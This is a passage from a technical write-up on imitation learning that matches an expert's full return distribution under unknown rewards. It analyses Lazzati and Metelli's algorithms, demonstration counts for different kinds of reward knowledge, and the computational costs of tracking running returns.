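| Running return under r₁ | Running return under r₂ | Average | Total penalty after b₁ | Total penalty after b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
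| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The learner should play b₁ in the top row and b₂ in the bottom row. If it planned for the average of the two rewards, it would remember only a running return of 1 in both rows, so it couldn't tell the rows apart.

Responding to one pair at a time doesn't solve the problem, because the learner might alternate between two policies that each do well under only one reward and never try a policy that does fairly well under both.

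Keeping track of more running returns quickly becomes expensive. With H = 5 and a grid spacing of θ = 0.05, a running return can take 101 values, from 0 to 5. The number of combinations grows as follows:

| Rewards to track | Combinations of running returns |
|---|---|
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10,201 |
| 3 | 1,030,301 |
| 10 | about 10²⁰ |

The learner needs a decision for each combination in each state and at each step. Even for a single known reward, Lazzati and Metelli find the policy with a linear program that has one unknown for each combination of state, action, step and running return. In a simulation with this grid, 300 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, the program would have about 760,000 unknowns. To save time, they did not solve it and measured only the error in the estimated return distribution. Tracking three rewards would increase the number of unknowns to about 7.7 billion.

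If the true reward is on a short list, a learner can feasibly track one running return per candidate, and Lazzati and Metelli extend their linear program to do this. But in the full robust problem, every round of the game can add a new reward. A learner that tracks enough different rewards ends up remembering its whole history, so it saves nothing over a general history-dependent policy.

These obstacles may be avoidable. Matching average returns requires matching only the occupancy measure, even though the number of trajectories is exponential there too. A similar shortcut could exist for return distributions, and one does exist in a special case.

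### Replaying the demonstrations

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, so the same action in the same state at the same step always leads to the same next state. As before, every run begins in s₀. The learner can then match the expert without an oracle:

1. Before each run, choose one of the N demonstrations at random.
2. Play its actions in the recorded order.

This method and its analysis are original. Because the start state is fixed and the environment is deterministic, playing the recorded actions reproduces the recorded trajectory. The learner therefore produces each trajectory as often as it occurs in the demonstrations, so under any reward, its return distribution before rounding equals that of the demonstrations.

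With the grid in Theorem 5.1, rounding moves the observed return distribution by at most ε/2. By the triangle inequality, the learner is within 1.5ε of the expert under every reward, which is slightly better than the 2ε in Theorem 5.2. In the running example, the learner stores about three million actions, ten for each of 305,000 demonstrations. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, all the demonstrations are identical and one is enough.

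In this case, the number of possible trajectories can still grow exponentially with H, the search for the worst reward still has many local maxima, and different rewards still require different running returns. The learner avoids these obstacles by copying the observed distribution over trajectories, which works for every reward at once. Any hardness in the oracle's problem must therefore come from random transitions.

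The four-state example shows why replaying recorded actions fails when transitions are random. The expert plays a₁, a₁, a₁ when chance leads to s₁, and a₁, a₁, a₂ when it leads to s₂. A learner that picks one of these recordings in advance ends up in the other recording's state half the time, and its last action then differs from the expert's. If the demonstrations are evenly split between the two recordings, the learner in effect chooses a₁ or a₂ with equal probability in s₃, and this policy has a robust distance of ½ from the expert. More demonstrations don't help, because the learner's last action still doesn't depend on whether it reached s₁ or s₂.

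A small amount of randomness adds little error. If each step departs from its usual outcome with probability at most κ, the probability that either a recording or its replay contains a departure is at most about 2κH. Their returns can differ by at most H, so replaying adds at most about 2κH² to the error. For H = 10, this bound is 0.02 when κ = 0.0001, but 2 when κ = 0.01, which is a fifth of the largest possible return.

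The learner could also watch the states as they occur and switch to a demonstration with the same history. In the four-state example, this works as soon as the data include both s₁ and s₂. In larger environments, the learner soon runs out of matching demonstrations. The earlier environment with 10 states and 10 steps moves at random among nine states after the start. With 305,000 demonstrations, about 44% of new runs there still match the states of at least one demonstration after six moves, 6% do after seven, and fewer than 0.1% do through the final step.

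Once no demonstration's history matches its own, the learner has to decide which differences between histories it can ignore. If it knew the reward, it could look for demonstrations that reached the same state with a similar running return. When the reward is unknown, two histories may have the same running return under one possible reward and very different returns under another. The oracle therefore also has to find a compromise that works for every possible reward.

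The guarantee requires so little of a learner that a program can satisfy it by only playing back recordings, without planning or representing any goal. The guarantee applies to the expert's environment and starting state. If someone later locks a door on the recorded route, the program will repeat the same actions and be blocked.

The same limitation applies to the oracle's policy, because the mismatch L(π) depends only on trajectories the policy can produce in the original environment. The oracle may therefore choose any action after a history with probability zero, such as one that follows an unexpected disturbance.

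## How much must be known about the reward

The minimax oracle looks for a policy that matches the expert under every reward between 0 and 1, but a learner often knows more about the reward than its range. For example, a bank has records of its traders' profits, and a carmaker may know that drivers care about speed and comfort but not how much each matters to them. Such knowledge can reduce the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of several thousand, because the policy has to match the expert under fewer rewards.

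The figures below are for an environment with S = 300 states, A = 5 actions and H = 5 steps. The learner's return distribution must be within ε = 0.5 of the expert's in Wasserstein distance, with probability at least 0.95 (δ = 0.05). Here ε now stands for the learner's total error.

### A known reward

Lazzati and Metelli give two algorithms for learners that know the whole reward table. Both round the rewards to a grid, so that the running return can take only a limited number of values. RS-KT, for learners that also know the transition model, estimates the expert's return distribution from the demonstrations and solves a linear program to find the policy whose return distribution is closest to that estimate. RS-BC, which doesn't need the transition model, counts how often the expert took each action in each state and at each running return, then acts with the same frequencies.

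RS-KT has to estimate only one distribution on a line, so the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't depend on S or A. The proof allows an error of ε′ = ε/(4H) in the cumulative distribution function. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality then gives

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε′²) = (8H²/ε²) · ln(2/δ) = 800 · ln 40 ≈ 2,950.

The published proof ends with a 2 instead of the 8, which would give 738, but the 2 doesn't follow from the proof's choice of ε′.

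RS-BC needs enough expert data for each combination of state, step and running return. Its bound on the number of demonstrations is of order SAH⁶/ε³, ignoring logarithms and treating δ as fixed. With the constants from the proof, the bound is about 2.5 × 10¹⁴. Lazzati and Metelli conjecture that the dependence on ε is unavoidable, but they think H⁶ may be too high.

### Rewards seen only in the demonstrations

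As Lazzati and Metelli point out, RS-BC needs to know the reward only along recorded trajectories, because those are the only rewards it adds up. A trader's records are therefore enough, even though they show the profit only on trades the trader made, not on those the trader turned down. The learner may later take an action whose reward it has never seen, and then it can't work out its running return. But this happens only after it reaches a combination of state and running return that is missing from the data, and the error bound already covers the worst case for such runs.

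RS-KT needs the whole reward table because its linear program also includes policies that do things the expert never did. An original modification avoids this by setting every missing reward to zero and adding a penalty to the objective equal to the expected number of missing rewards that a policy encounters in one run. The objective is still linear.

Let m be the expert's penalty. The zeros distort the expert's return distribution by at most m, so the best achievable objective rises by at most 2m. The zeros also distort the learner's returns, but by no more than the learner's penalty, which the objective already includes. The total error therefore grows by at most 2m.

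If the expert collects a particular reward with probability x per run, that reward is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − x)^N. The product x(1 − x)^N is at most 1/(eN), and the table has SAH entries, so m is at most SAH/(eN) on average. With 15,000 demonstrations, 2m is at most 0.37 on average. Sampling error adds at most 0.11 with probability 0.95, which leaves 0.02 for rounding.

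### A list of candidates

Suppose the learner has a list of d reward tables and knows that one of them is correct. With a known transition model, it can estimate the expert's return distribution under each candidate and look for the policy whose largest mismatch is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli apply the union bound to the d estimates, which gives

N = (8H²/ε²) · ln(2d/δ).

For ten candidates, this is 800 · ln 400, or about 4,790 demonstrations. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 1,840, so a million candidates require about 14,000.

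The learner keeps a running return for each of the d candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this is enough memory for a policy to match the expert's return distribution under every candidate, provided the policy takes each action as often as the expert does when the state and the d running returns are the same.

In the four-state example, suppose the two candidates are the original rewards and the swapped ones. When the learner reaches s₃, its running returns under the two candidates are 1 and 0 if it came through s₁, and 0 and 1 if it came through s₂. It can therefore play a₁ in one case and a₂ in the other, as the expert does. This matches the expert's return distribution under both candidates, although the learner never identifies which one is correct.

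The bound depends on the length of the list, not on whether behaviour could identify the true reward. It is the same for ten candidates that explain the demonstrations equally well as for ten that predict very different behaviour. Candidates that differ only by a constant count as one, because adding a constant to every reward leaves all Wasserstein distances unchanged.

Computation is the harder part, because every candidate adds another running return to track. With a grid spacing of θ = ε/(4H) = 0.025, the linear program has about SAH · 201^d unknowns, which is 1.5 million for one candidate, 61 billion for three and 8 × 10²⁶ for ten. Most combinations of ten running returns can never occur, and leaving them out reduces the program to at most one unknown for each possible full or partial trajectory, about 2.5 × 10¹³ in total. This is still far too many to solve for, so a learner with ten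 candidates could have enough demonstrations but no practical way to use them.

If the transition model is unknown, the number of demonstrations also grows exponentially with d. Lazzati and Metelli's version of RS-BC for a list of candidates has a bound of order

S A H^(4+2d) d² / ε^(2+d),

again ignoring logarithms and treating δ as fixed. Each new candidate multiplies this by H²/ε, which is 50 here, in addition to the factor d² and constants that also grow with d. The algorithm has to see what the expert does in each combination of state and running returns. With a known transition model, the learner can instead calculate how its own choices in an unfamiliar situation would affect its returns.

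### Rewards built from known features

A carmaker that knows what drivers care about, but not how much, can describe the reward as a weighted sum of d known features with unknown weights. Lazzati and Metelli suggest treating each feature as a candidate reward and running the same algorithms. They only sketch this extension, and it has two gaps.

One is that they allow the weights to change from step to step, so a feature's running total no longer determines the return. Suppose an environment has one state, three steps and a single feature that is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂. The expert plays either a₁, a₂, a₁ or a₂, a₁, a₂, with equal probability. After two steps the running total is 1 either way, so a learner that remembers only this total chooses between a₁ and a₂ with equal probability at the last step. If the weights are 1, 0 and 1, the expert's return is 0 or 2 with equal probability, while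 the learner's return is 1 with probability 0.5. The Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions is 0.5.

The other gap affects the version for known transitions, even when the weights stay the same. That version matches the distribution of each feature's total separately, but the return also depends on which totals occur together. In the four-state example, the true reward is the sum of two features, one worth 1 in s₁ and the other worth 1 for playing a₂ in s₃. Under the expert's policy, each total is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner that chooses its action in s₃ by tossing a coin produces the same two distributions, so the algorithm may accept it as a perfect match, although its return distribution is 0.5 away from the expert's.

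The sketch's bound for known transitions grows only like ln d, which cannot hold in general. With one feature for each of the SA state-action pairs, and weights that change from step to step, every reward table is a weighted sum of features. The bound would then imply that the number of demonstrations needed grows like ln(SA), but matching the expert under every reward table takes on the order of S demonstrations.

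A learner can close both gaps by comparing return distributions for every possible weighting, which again requires a minimax oracle. An original calculation gives the cost for ten features, assuming that features and weights lie between −1 and 1 and rewards between 0 and 1. Rounding each weight to a multiple of 0.005 changes it by at most 0.0025 and changes a reward by at most 0.025, which the union bound can tolerate here. Each weight then has 401 possible values, so

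N = 800 · (10 ln 401 + ln 40) ≈ 51,000.

If the weights can change from step to step, there are 50 of them and N is about 243,000. Neither number depends on the size of the state space.

### The cases compared

For a learner that knows only the range of the rewards, the oracle's policy has twice the error of the estimates, so the estimates must be accurate to 0.25. The grid then has 41 values, and the reward table has SAH = 7,500 entries. This gives

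N = 800 · (7,500 ln 41 + ln 40) ≈ 22.3 million.

Lazzati and Metelli's own slightly looser formula gives between 40 and 44 million, depending on whether one uses the grid from the theorem or from its proof.

Except when rewards are observed, all the bounds for known transitions have the form (8H²/ε²) · (ln M + ln(2/δ)), where M is the number of rewards the guarantee must cover after rounding.

| What the learner knows about the reward | M | Demonstrations that suffice |
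|---|---|---|
| Every entry of the table | 1 | 2,950 |
| A list of ten candidates | 10 | 4,790 |
| The rewards in the demonstrations | – | 15,000, for the average case |
| Ten features with constant weights | 401¹⁰ | 51,000 |
| Ten features with weights that can change at each step | 401⁵⁰ | 243,000 |
| Only the range from 0 to 1 | 41⁷⁵⁰⁰ | 22.3 million |

The third, fourth and fifth rows come from the original calculations above. All rows assume the learner can solve the optimisation problem exactly.

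Knowing the transitions lowers these bounds more than knowing the reward does. A learner that has the transition model but not the reward needs 22.3 million demonstrations, while RS-BC, which has the reward but not the transition model, needs 2.5 × 10¹⁴.

These are worst-case upper bounds, and typical environments may need far fewer demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli simulated random environments of this size with known rewards. With 20 demonstrations, the estimated return distribution was off by 0.169 on average, which would give RS-KT an error of at most about 0.34. RS-BC's error was also 0.169 with 20 demonstrations and still 0.166 with 10,000. This suggests that in these environments even a poor imitator's return distribution is fairly close to the expert's, so they may be unusually easy at this level of accuracy.

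### Is the extra cost real?

The increase from 2,950 to 22.3 million could be because an unknown reward makes the problem much harder or because the proof gives a loose bound. At least part of the increase comes from the unknown reward, since matching averages under every reward requires at least on the order of S demonstrations even when the transitions are known. Lazzati and Metelli cite this lower bound from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*.

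An original example shows where the dependence on S comes from. After the first step, the environment moves at every step to one of S − 1 = 299 states, chosen uniformly at random regardless of what the learner does. The expert has a fixed action for each state and step, drawn at random from the five available. From step 2 onwards, the reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other.

A learner that doesn't know the reward has to guess the action in any state that it hasn't seen at that step, and four guesses out of five are wrong. Over the four steps, its average return falls short of the expert's by at least

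4 · (4/5) · (1 − 1/299)^N.

After 550 demonstrations the shortfall is still about 0.5. A learner that knows the reward can look up the right action in the table, even for states it has never seen.

This example doesn't prove that an unknown reward requires more demonstrations when there are 300 states, since 550 is less than 2,950, but it does when there are 3,000. RS-KT still needs only 2,950 demonstrations, while a learner that doesn't know the reward would fall short by about 1.2 on average with the same data. The difference keeps growing as the number of states increases.

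The number of demonstrations needed for 300 states is between about 550 and 22.3 million. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* narrows this range for deterministic experts and average returns. If the transitions are known, an efficient algorithm has a shortfall of at most order SH^(3/2)/N. No algorithm can guarantee better than order H^(3/2)/N when there are three or more states. Ignoring constants, the upper bound gives about 6,700 demonstrations for a shortfall of 0.5.

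Matching the whole return distribution of an arbitrary expert may well be harder than this. But Lazzati and Metelli prove no lower bounds for their rates, so there is no proof that the task requires millions of demonstrations. The chaining estimate, which lowers the order from SAH³/ε² to SAH²/ε², also suggests that 22.3 million is too high.

### Knowing the expert instead

Information about the expert can make up for missing information about the reward. If the expert is Markovian, the learner can use behavioural cloning and copy how often the expert takes each action in each state at each step. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for both, so if the learner's action probabilities match the expert's, its distribution over trajectories does too. Behavioural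 cloning doesn't require a reward, a transition model or an oracle.

If the two distributions over trajectories are within τ of each other in total variation distance, the return distributions are within Hτ under every reward, because no probability has to move further than H. The Markovian policy has about SAH unknown probabilities, which suggests a total variation error of order √(SAH/N) and hence a need for about SAH³/ε² demonstrations. That is the same order as the bound for the oracle. It also agrees with the best upper bound that Lazzati and Metelli found for average returns, which comes from Foster, Block and Misra (2024), *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*

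The cost falls much further if the expert is also deterministic. One demonstration of a state at a given step then reveals the expert's action there for good, and the learner can go wrong only in a state that no demonstration visited at that step. By the same calculation as for missing rewards, a run reaches such a state with probability at most SH/(eN) on average. The robust distance is therefore at most

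SH²/(eN)

on average, which drops to 0.5 after about 5,500 demonstrations. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier*, SH²/N is also the best possible rate for the average return of a deterministic expert when the transitions are unknown. Up to a constant, such a learner therefore gets the whole return distribution, under every reward, for the price of the average.

Lazzati and Metelli tested Markovian experts in small random environments with two states, two actions and five steps. The table compares the average Wasserstein error of behavioural cloning with that of their own algorithms, which also had the reward:

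| Algorithm | 20 demonstrations | 10,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.085 | 0.003 |
| RS-BC | 0.102 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.118 | 0.010 |

With history-dependent experts in environments of the same size, behavioural cloning got stuck at an error of 0.068, while RS-BC reached 0.005.

A learner can use a similar method for a history-dependent expert if it knows what the expert remembers. Lazzati and Metelli sketch a version of RS-BC that sorts histories into groups and copies the expert's action frequencies within each group. Two histories in the same group must still share a group after the same state and action are added to both. Grouping by running return satisfies this condition, as does grouping by the number of visits to a particular state. If the expert's choice depends only on the current state and the group, the learner can average within each group and still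 match the expert under every reward.

The number of demonstrations needed depends on the number of groups. In the running example, an expert that remembers only the previous state and action has up to 1,500 different memories, so the learner needs up to 1,500 times as many demonstrations. An expert that reacts to its return so far is harder to handle, because the learner can't compute that return without knowing the reward.

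People can easily violate the assumption that the expert is Markovian, as the lab members' answers in Lazzati and Metelli's earlier survey suggest. Small violations may also matter in long tasks, where standard cloning can do much worse than the best policy in its class, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

### Neither the reward nor the transitions

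The least informed learner has only demonstrations of an expert whose actions may depend on its whole history. Lazzati and Metelli have no theorem for this case. The estimates in their Theorem 5.1 use only the demonstrations, so this learner can still estimate the expert's return distribution under every reward. But it can't calculate the return distributions of its own policies, which the oracle needs to compare those policies.

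An original argument suggests that a polynomial number of demonstrations is enough even here. The learner can estimate the transition model from the demonstrations, which show where the expert's actions led. It then gives this estimate to the minimax oracle and adds a penalty for policies that rely on states and actions with little data. The expert's policy has a small penalty because the data come from its runs. The policy the oracle chooses has a total score at least as good as the expert's, so its penalty must be small too, and its returns in the real environment are close to those in the estimated one.

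Working through the error terms gives on the order of S²AH⁶/ε² demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is only a sketch, and the rate is probably not the best possible. Still, it suggests that the bound for a list of candidates grows exponentially because RS-BC copies the expert separately for each combination of running returns, not because the problem requires it. The drawback would be computational, since the learner would again depend on an oracle that nobody knows how to implement efficiently.
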